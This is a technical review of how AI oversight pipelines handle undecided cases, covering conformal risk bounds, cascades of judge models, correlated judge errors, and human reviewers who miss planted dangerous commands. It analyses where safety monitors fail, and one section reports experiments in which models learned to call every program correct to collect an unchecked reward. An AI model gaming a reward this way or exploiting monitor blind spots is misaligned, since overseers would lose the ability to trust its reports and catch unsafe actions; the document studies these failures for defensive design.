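*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) showed that its method can fail by an arbitrary amount unless the loss is monotone, meaning that it moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk isn't monotone, because lowering a threshold may add a right verdict or a wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives new guarantees for such cases, including selective classification. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares approaches, including one that aims for a stricter limit, α − β, where β allows for how much the result depends on any single calibration case.

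This gap probably matters little when the score is informative and data is plentiful. With 1,000 labelled comparisons and a 10% limit, the average risk in *SCOPE* was 9.7% to 9.9%. For a safety property, though, a designer has good reason to prefer the ordered tests.

### What strict limits cost

At strict limits, the thresholds in all three studies often left little for the check to decide.

| Task and judge or classifier | Labelled cases | Coverage at 5% limit | At 10% | At 20% |
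|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCOPE*: MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B | 1,000 | 7% | 54% | 95% |
| *SCOPE*: MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 80% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B judging Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B judging Llama-3.1-70B | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 53% |
| Basu: MASSIVE, small classifier | 549 | 83.9% | 100% | 100% |
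| Basu: NyayaBench v2, small classifier | 134 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 32.9% |

The third row is the best result at 5% among the 32 combinations in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where the judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. Basu's rows use the Clopper–Pearson bound with ordered tests, at 90% confidence. Their limit is also easier to meet, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the classifier leaves undecided.

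Basu compared nine ways of calculating the bound. On MASSIVE, where the classifier was right on over 90% of cases, six of the nine gave no usable threshold at a limit of 1%, and the other three gave coverage of 6%, 6% and 48.5%. On NyayaBench, where the classifier was wrong on 44% of cases, no method gave coverage above 7% at a limit of 5%.

Coverage depends on both the judge and the evidence available to it. The judges in *SCOPE* and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* are small or old models by the standards of late 2026, and better ones would presumably decide more cases. To improve the evidence, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* lets an unsure judge search the web and try again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. At a 20% limit, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of questions from 7% to 82%. However, searching made the judges less certain on 14% to 29% of questions.

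The other constraint is the number of labelled cases, and improving the judge does not remove it. Even if the judge makes no errors in calibration, the designer needs 59 decided cases to support an error limit of 5% with 95% confidence, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, or roughly three divided by the limit. Any error raises the number needed. Only cases above the confidence threshold count as decided, so the designer needs several times as many labelled cases in total if the judge is confident about only a small share of cases.

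### What the guarantee leaves out

A bound on selective risk limits the average error rate across all decided cases. Suppose 95% of the decided actions are file edits, of which the judge gets 1% wrong, and 5% are deletions, of which it gets 21% wrong. Its selective risk is 2%, which is within a 5% limit despite the high error rate on deletions. A separate threshold for each type of action would fix this, but each type would then need its own labelled cases. When Basu tried this at a 10% limit, only one of the eight request types in MASSIVE had enough data for a guarantee, and none of the 20 in NyayaBench did.

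Selective risk also counts both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, whereas a safety property usually limits only wrong acceptances. If all four errors at the 0.95 threshold were acceptances, and the judge accepted half of the 200 cases it decided, then 4% of its acceptances were wrong, even though its selective risk was 2%. The designer can instead set two thresholds on the estimated probability of harm, accept cases below the lower one, block cases above the upper one, and send the rest to the fallback. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* gives a worked software example of this for a judge that looks for made-up answers.

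The bound holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tested one kind of change by repeating its web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the top results were the same pages, but the average risk stayed within the limits. This suggests that the bound can tolerate changes in search results, but the test used the same questions. A designer who expects change can leave a margin for it. In Basu's tests, allowing for a rise of one percentage point in the error rate cut coverage on MASSIVE from 74% to 63%. The designer has to guess the margin in advance, and it offers little protection if an adversary chooses the inputs.

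The guarantee also depends on how the answers were labeled. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, another language model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with a reference. The bound therefore limits disagreement with that model, and if the two models tend to make the same errors, the calibration will not reveal them.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover cases on which the check abstains. In the invented example, the judge was wrong on 50 of the 500 cases, but on only four of the 200 it decided at the 0.95 threshold. The other 46 errors were among the 300 undecided cases, an error rate of about 15%. If the fallback is to use the judge's best guess on those cases, the overall error rate is still 10%, although the guarantee for the decided cases remains valid.

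### When abstaining makes a group worse off

Raising the threshold can even increase the error rate within a group. For example, in a group of 40 cases, a check might get 30 right, 20 of them with low confidence, and 10 wrong, all with high confidence. Without a threshold, the check is 75% accurate. A threshold that removes the low-confidence cases leaves 10 right and 10 wrong, so accuracy falls to 50%.

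Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in practice in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be untreated.

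As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose in every group, but unequally. When the classifier decided only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues also compared the classifiers with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group.

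They found that the problem is better fixed in training than by adjusting the threshold. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which a designer may not have. For an agent's actions, the groups that matter may be unusual kinds of command that nobody has thought to label.

Later work makes the correction during calibration. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels, on 15 datasets in which one class is rarer than the other, such as fraudulent payments. The standard method ensures that the set contains the true label in, say, 90% of all cases. It can meet that target on the common class alone. On the most imbalanced data, under 1% of the rare cases had sets that contained the true label. Calibrating each class separately raised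 that share by 61.7 percentage points on average.

Separate calibration is especially useful for oversight because it limits the miss rate. Suppose the designer calibrates on unsafe actions alone, so that the set includes "unsafe" for at least 95% of them, and the pipeline accepts an action only if its set contains just "safe". The pipeline will then accept, on average, at most 5% of unsafe actions, however rare they are. In the example of 10,000 actions, that is at most 5 of the 100 unsafe undecided ones, which is within the error budget of 9.92. The calibration cases must again be ones that the strong check left undecided. The method needs at least 19 such cases for a 5% limit and 999 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. With only these minimum numbers, the sets for safe actions will often include "unsafe" too, and those actions will go to the fallback.

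### Does training produce the abstention that the formula predicts?

A developer can train a model to abstain, instead of adding a threshold afterwards, by penalising wrong answers in its reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this on grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when λ is below p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 at 70.1% accuracy.

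With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the break-even point, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of new problems. That is less than it should answer under the formula, because with a penalty of 9 it should still answer any problem it gets right more than nine times in ten, and a model that averages 70% very likely has many of those. The model seems to have learned to apply the rule to its average accuracy instead of to each problem.

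Bottman and Oblomkov's other experiments suggest a reason. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a set of logic puzzles, the researchers found that an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdicts on nearly all the others by about the same amount, so early in training the model was in effect learning one general tendency.

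Most of their work concerns a reward that fails open. They ask a model whether a program is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can confirm. It receives a reward of b for "correct", without any check, and r for a confirmed bug. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, it gets an average reward of pr for reporting a bug in a buggy program. When pr is less than b, the model gets a higher average reward by calling every program correct.

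In seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and maths problems, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving up on the honest answer. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 did. Just below 1, the outcome depended on timing, because the model got better with practice at producing answers that the checker accepts. On one set of puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, the share of honest answers fell to 6–48% across four runs, then recovered to 68–85%. When Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward, the model gave up on the honest answer in all four runs, because the lottery did not reward improvement.

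Rewarding the honest answer much more has a drawback. At pr/b = 3, two code models reported most of the bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training. On the puzzles, starting with a high reward and cutting it once the model had improved worked better. Models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest at a reward ratio where models trained at that ratio from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

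These models are small (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and many of the results come from one or two runs, so the exact break-even points may not hold for larger models. But the experiments give a good reason not to infer a model's abstention threshold from the penalty used to train it. Training changes both how often the model is right and how readily it abstains, so the developer has to recalibrate the threshold on fresh labelled cases after training.

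## Passing undecided cases to another automated judge

Many pipelines use a cascade, in which one check passes the cases it leaves undecided to another automated judge. How well a cascade works depends heavily on whether the next judge is better or worse than the one that abstained.

### Upward and downward cascades

In an upward cascade, a judge that takes little compute goes first and passes the cases it cannot decide to a stronger one. Most published cascades have this order, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes cascades in general this way. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an upward cascade that screens conversations for harmful requests. A lightweight classifier handles most of the traffic and refers doubtful exchanges to a second stage. An earlier system might have refused those exchanges outright.

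An upward cascade is meant to save money. If the cheap judge costs a tenth as much as the strong one and decides 80% of cases, the cascade costs 30% as much as using the strong judge for everything. The drawback is that the cheap judge's confident mistakes go uncorrected, because those cases never reach the strong judge.

In a downward cascade, the strong check goes first and a weaker judge decides the cases that the check cannot. This happens when a proof checker times out and a language model decides instead, or when a model grades the mathematical answers that a rule-based grader cannot match. Most of the mistakes come from the weaker judge. In the example of 10,000 actions, the strong check accepted 0.08 unsafe actions on average and the judge accepted 10.

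Results for upward cascades are therefore little help in judging downward ones. Studies of upward cascades typically show that the cascade does nearly as well as its strongest judge at a lower cost. These studies never measure how a weaker judge does on the cases where the strongest check abstained, which is what a designer needs to know before passing those cases down.

### A cascade with a guarantee

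The best-known cascade of model judges with a guarantee runs upward. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, had models judge which of two answers people would prefer. Their cascade works as follows:

1. Collect a few example comparisons from each of several human annotators, typically five examples from each of five people.
2. Prompt the judge once per annotator, each time showing it that person's examples, so that it imitates five different people.
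3. Average the five sets of probabilities. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence score.
4. If the score reaches this judge's threshold, give the verdict. Otherwise, pass the comparison to the next, stronger judge.
5. If the last judge also falls short of its threshold, abstain.

Jung and colleagues call step 2 "simulated annotators". On one dataset, it cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people from 0.217 to 0.095. But when they gave the examples random labels, the gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement probably came from asking several times with varied examples rather than from imitating real people.

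Each judge has its own threshold, which Jung and colleagues set with the ordered tests described for single judges. If α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, the guarantee is

**P(verdict agrees with people | the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α**

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases. They used δ = 10% and 500 labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users chat with two models and pick the better answer. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each row below summarises 1,000 random splits of the data.

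| Method | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set with no allowance for luck | 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full cascade | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 decides everything | 80% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Full cascade | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Cascade with Mixtral-8×7B in place of GPT-4 | 80% | 68.3% | 90.8% |

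At the 85% target, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. In the last row, three weak judges together met a target that GPT-4 usually missed when it had to decide every comparison, but they left 32% of comparisons undecided. The guarantee also held in over 90% of splits when the calibration answers came from different chatbots than the test answers, though coverage fell slightly.

This guarantee has two gaps for oversight. First, it covers agreement with human preference (on Chatbot Arena, one person's choice per comparison), and people can prefer a false answer or an unsafe action. A designer could use verified labels of "safe" and "unsafe" instead, but would have to collect them. Second, the cascade abstains when every judge is unsure, which happened on 37% of comparisons at the 85% target, so it still needs a fallback.

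### Ending with a person, and learning what to pass on

One possible fallback is a human expert. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a cascade in which a small model answers first. If confidence in that answer is low, a larger model answers, and if the system is still too uncertain, a person decides. They counted a referral to the person as a tenth as bad as an error. The system used the person's answers to adjust its thresholds over time.

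They tested it on four sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Across 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total cost of errors, computing and referrals than either model with the same option to refer on three of the four sets. The gain was unclear on MedQA, a set of US medical board exam questions, and they suspect that the confidence estimates were poor there. Those estimates worked best when the larger model checked the smaller one's answer. With this check, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra cost on easy science questions than switching entirely to the larger model did. On both medical sets, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

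Two features of the design would be risky in oversight. First, the system refers a case to the person when its confidence estimate is unstable, whether that estimate is high or low, so it can release the larger model's answer with a steady estimate of 50%. Second, the system learns only from the cases it refers, so nobody corrects its confident mistakes. The experiments also treat the person's answer as the truth.

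A learned rule might choose which cases to pass on better than a confidence threshold does. Li (2026) tested this in a preregistered analysis in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. A model with 4 billion parameters reads an article about a medical trial and answers whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. It can pass a question on to Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model. The larger model was less accurate on this task, with 87.5% of 1,218 test questions right, against 92.7% for the small model, which Li had trained for it.

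The learned rule did no better than passing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma. When the small model passed on 10% of questions, both rules gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%. At 20%, they gave 91.6% and 91.7%, below the small model's accuracy alone. A perfect rule would have reached 95.7%, but the learned rule had few examples to learn from because Gemma was right and the small model wrong on only 37 questions, while the small model was right and Gemma wrong on 100. Li released the model without deferral.

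Chen had a similar result with learned routers, which choose one model for each question. Among 15 models, a perfect router would have been 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The best of four learned routers captured about 9% of that gain, which could be chance, and two others did worse than the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini with a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model. Chen's explanation is that a question carries little information about which model will get it right when strong models disagree.

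### A cheap signal measured against a stronger one

Anthropic uses a different kind of judge to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

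On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 10,000 others, so the stronger classifier would flag only about 1 in 14 of the conversations that self-assessment flags.

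These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. They also cannot show how well self-assessment would work as a fallback for that classifier, because when the classifier gives no verdict, there is nothing to compare with. Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other methods, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that those methods had missed. In that role, self-assessment adds flags and does not have to clear any cases.

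### Undecided cases are harder than average

A judge's accuracy on a general test set can overstate its accuracy as a fallback, because undecided cases are often harder.

Of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, 180 are unsafe. The strong check decides 80 of the unsafe actions and leaves 100 undecided. Suppose a designer tests a judge on all 180 and it misses 14, or 7.8%, which is below the earlier error budget of 9.92%. If 13 of those misses are among the 100 undecided actions, the judge's miss rate as a fallback is 13%, which exceeds the budget.

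The overall miss rate does set a limit on how bad things can be. If m is the overall miss rate and s is the share of unsafe cases that the strong check leaves undecided, then

**miss rate on undecided cases ≤ m / s**

In the example, this limit is 7.8% divided by 0.556, or 14%. The limit becomes useless as the strong check improves. If the check decided 95% of unsafe cases, a judge with an overall miss rate of 5% could miss all the rest.

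Li's results show the effect in a real cascade. The table, calculated from the published figures, gives the accuracy of both models when the small model passes its least confident 20% of answers to the larger one.

| | 975 questions kept | 243 questions passed on | All 1,218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 97.4% | 73.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.2% | 68.7% | 87.5% |

Gemma made more than twice as many errors on the questions it received as an accuracy of 87.5% would predict. The small model's own discarded guesses on those questions were slightly more accurate. When the small model passed half the questions to Gemma, combined accuracy was 87.7%, compared with an expected 90.1% if it had passed a random half. Gemma made 63 more errors than the small model in total, and 61 of these were on the half that the small model found harder.

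People also find the cases where the cascade abstains harder to judge. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each comparison they studied. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer when the cascade gave a verdict, and 82% did when it abstained.

A case can be hard for a proof checker but easy for a language model. A solver may abstain because a plain English sentence doesn't fit its vocabulary, or because a loop runs too long for its time limit. A model might judge either case correctly at once. In Li's cascade, both judges were language models reading the same text, so it is unsurprising that they struggled with the same questions. How much harder the undecided cases are for the fallback depends on why the strong check abstained, and the only way to measure this is to test the fallback on those cases.

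### Judges that err together

A designer who distrusts one fallback judge may add another and release an action only if both approve. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two judges that assess false claims. If the judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

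**p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))**

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula also applies to unsafe actions. Suppose each judge misses 10% of the 100 unsafe undecided actions in the example.

| Correlation between errors | Unsafe actions both approve | Share of the first judge's misses the second catches |
|---|---|---|
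| 0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 6.4 | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0% |

A second judge still helps at a correlation of 0.36, but the pair accepts four times as many errors as the designer would predict by multiplying 10% by 10%. Adding the second judge also blocks more safe actions. If each judge independently rejects 10% of safe actions by mistake, the pair blocks 361 of the 1,900 safe undecided actions, compared with 190 for one judge.

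In experiments on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairs from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

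The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge from another family replaces the second judge, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the new judge misses 15% of unsafe actions instead of 10%. The pair then approves 4.3 of every 100 unsafe actions, slightly more than before. Changing suppliers helps only if the new judge is also accurate enough.

Judges from different suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so this problem may persist as judges improve.

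Adding still more judges brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

**9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2**

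A panel of judges with this correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges, however many join it. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The judges are also older models, such as GPT-4o. But the gap between 72% and 94% is much too large for a few odd items to explain, and Kohli estimates that shared difficulty accounts for only 7% of it.

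With three or more judges, correlations between pairs are not enough to predict how often all of them fail. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and every pair jointly misses 1%, as independent judges would. The share missed by all three could be anywhere from zero to 1%, but full independence would give 0.1%. Chen proves the general point and measures it on competition mathematics. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. No vote, router or cascade that returns one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. An oversight pipeline can also block an action, but if every judge approves an unsafe one, their verdicts give no reason to block it.

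Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that each accept both share an error. Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, both judges accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those ten they also accept the true claim. The test detects the errors in those six pairs but misses the other four, where the judges consistently hold the false view. A designer could similarly ask the fallback judges whether an action is authorised and, separately, whether it is unauthorised. Many contradictions would be a good reason to reject the two judges, but a low number would not show that they are reliable.

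### When an automated fallback is defensible

The evidence supports letting a weaker judge accept undecided cases if three conditions hold. The designer has measured how often the judge misses unsafe cases among those the strong check actually left undecided, those misses fit within an error budget, and the judge's errors are sufficiently independent of errors elsewhere in the pipeline.

A fallback judge's independence depends partly on what it reads. If it reads the same incomplete file as the strong check, it has no better basis for a verdict. If a model mistranslated the policy for the solver, the fallback judge should read the original policy. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also accept the agent's mistaken reasoning.

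With several judges, the designer can avoid estimating correlations by testing the whole combination. The unsafe undecided actions that the combination releases count against the budget, and that count already includes every error the judges share. For the limit of 9.92%, testing the combination on 29 unsafe undecided actions is enough for 95% confidence if it releases none of them. If it releases one, the test needs 46. Finding these actions takes the most work. If 5% of undecided actions are unsafe, somebody has to investigate about 580 undecided actions to find 29 unsafe ones.

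During a trial, the pipeline can block every undecided action and record what the judge would have decided, so the judge's mistakes don't release unsafe actions. Investigators can then examine a random sample of the blocked actions to estimate the judge's miss rate on the cases it would face as a fallback.

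## Handing undecided cases to a person

If no automated judge fits the error budget, the main alternative to blocking is to ask a person. People can do things that a model reading a file can't, such as phoning the customer or asking a colleague whether the backup exists. But they also overlook things, get tired and take time, so a human reviewer is one more check with a miss rate, a cost and a limited capacity.

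### When asking is worth it

Learning to defer is the study of systems that choose, case by case, between deciding and handing the decision to someone else. The basic rule is to hand over when

**person's expected loss + cost of asking < machine's expected loss**

Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and asking a person carries a loss of 1. If the machine has a 70% chance of deciding a case correctly, its expected loss is 3. If the person has an 85% chance, handing the case over has an expected loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and is worthwhile. If the person has only a 75% chance, the expected loss is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 and the machine should decide. An abstention threshold gives the same result in both cases, because it depends only on the machine's confidence.

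*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with several experts, which may be people or models. The developer trains the machine, then leaves it unchanged and counts it as one of the experts. Choosing an expert carries a penalty α if that expert is wrong, plus a fee β for asking, and a second program learns to choose the expert with the lowest expected total. Training this program normally requires every expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive when the experts are doctors. The paper's method asks at most one expert per training case. In tests, it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries.

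This approach assumes that an expert's accuracy depends only on the case, but a person's accuracy also depends on how many cases they have already seen and what they have been told about this one.

### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

With a perfect reviewer and the costs used earlier (C = 1,000 for accepting an unsafe action, B = 10 for blocking a safe one and r = 2 for a review), review was the cheapest choice for any action with a probability of harm q between 0.002 and 0.8. Now suppose the reviewer approves a share m of unsafe actions but never blocks a safe one. A review then costs r + qmC on average, and it is the cheapest choice when

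**r / ((1 − m)C) < q < (B − r) / (B + mC)**

| Reviewer's miss rate | Range of q in which review is cheapest | Cost of review at q = 5% (blocking costs 9.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 to 0.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.002 to 0.073 | 7 |
| 50% | 0.004 to 0.016 | 27 |
| 86.4% | None | 45.2 |

The upper limit falls fastest. If the reviewer misses 10% of unsafe actions, an action with a 20% chance of being unsafe should be blocked without review, because the harm from the reviewer's mistakes would outweigh the lost work.

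In the last row, review would have to be cheaper than accepting, which requires q above 0.0147, and cheaper than blocking, which requires q below 0.0092. No q meets both conditions. Review has most to offer where accepting and blocking are equally bad, at q = B/(B + C), or about 0.0099. There, each costs 9.90 and this reviewer costs 10.55. In general, review can be worthwhile for some action only if the share of unsafe actions the reviewer catches satisfies

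**1 − m > r(B + C) / (BC)**

which is 20.2% with these costs. A quicker look with r = 1 would need to catch only 10.1%.

Reviewers also block safe actions by mistake. If a reviewer with a 10% miss rate also blocks 10% of safe actions, the range shrinks to between 0.0033 and 0.064. Singh and colleagues found a similar limit in their cost model, in which sending uncertain cases to a person saved money only if the person was wrong less than 18% of the time.

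### Who catches a dangerous command?

The 86.4% miss rate comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

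The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester caught | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to a designer who wants people to back up the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so they did worst on the commands where the classifier most needed help.

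In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 1% were dangerous. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, since people may reject a plan because they want something different. The planted commands are much better evidence than either figure.

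The study has limits as a guide to fallbacks. It tested routine prompts, not prompts that another check had already flagged, and users may read more carefully when they know a check could not decide. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and undecided actions are often harder to judge. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

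Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users usually chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

None of this evidence directly measures the miss rate of a person who reviews undecided cases, but it suggests that a default assumption of 10% is optimistic. In the example of 10,000 actions, 100 of the undecided actions are unsafe. A reviewer who missed 86.4% of those would let through about 86, while the error budget allows 9.92.

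### Telling people that the system deferred

Two experiments tested whether people decide differently when they know a machine has deferred to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own guess was right on half of them.

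| Message with the photograph | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult photograph, but did not measure how long people spent. Showing people the model's guess reduced their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the guess was wrong and appeared without a note that the model had deferred, people were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Correct guesses helped less than wrong guesses hurt, because people already tended to be right on the photographs the model got right.

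People also found these photographs hard. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were correct about 96% of the time. Those volunteers were not the people who judged these photographs, and the researchers had picked a difficult sample, but the gap is a good reason not to estimate a reviewer's accuracy from ordinary cases.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical experiment that found a harmful effect. The researchers gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians chose treatments for each patient, judging three patients alone and then six with a model's help. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every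 wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

The table covers the conditions on which the model's prediction was wrong or hidden.

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Shown the wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

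Hiding the wrong predictions avoided the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% when they worked alone. The difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% could be chance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on screen may have come to mind more easily. To prevent the first problem, they had made clinicians tick a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Clinicians always assessed the patients without predictions first, so tiredness may also explain part of the increase in missed treatments.

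Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Bondi and colleagues' participants had one question to answer, whereas the clinicians saw predictions on some questions alongside a deferral on others. An approval screen for an agent's action may resemble what the clinicians saw. If it shows nine green ticks and one grey "undecided", a reviewer may read the grey mark as "no problem found". A designer who adds such a screen has to test how often reviewers miss problems with it in place, because they may miss far fewer without it.

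### Referral in breast screening

In routine German breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites whose radiologists could choose to use an AI system. The system tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. It left the remaining 42% or so unclassified for the radiologists to decide, though they still read every scan.

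A radiologist read the scan and gave a verdict before seeing whether the system had flagged anything as suspicious. An alert appeared only if the system had flagged a region and the radiologist's verdict was "unsuspicious". It marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of these, and 204 turned out to have cancer.

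After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same number of women for further tests. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the system tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged scans and 99 seconds on scans it flagged as highly suspicious.

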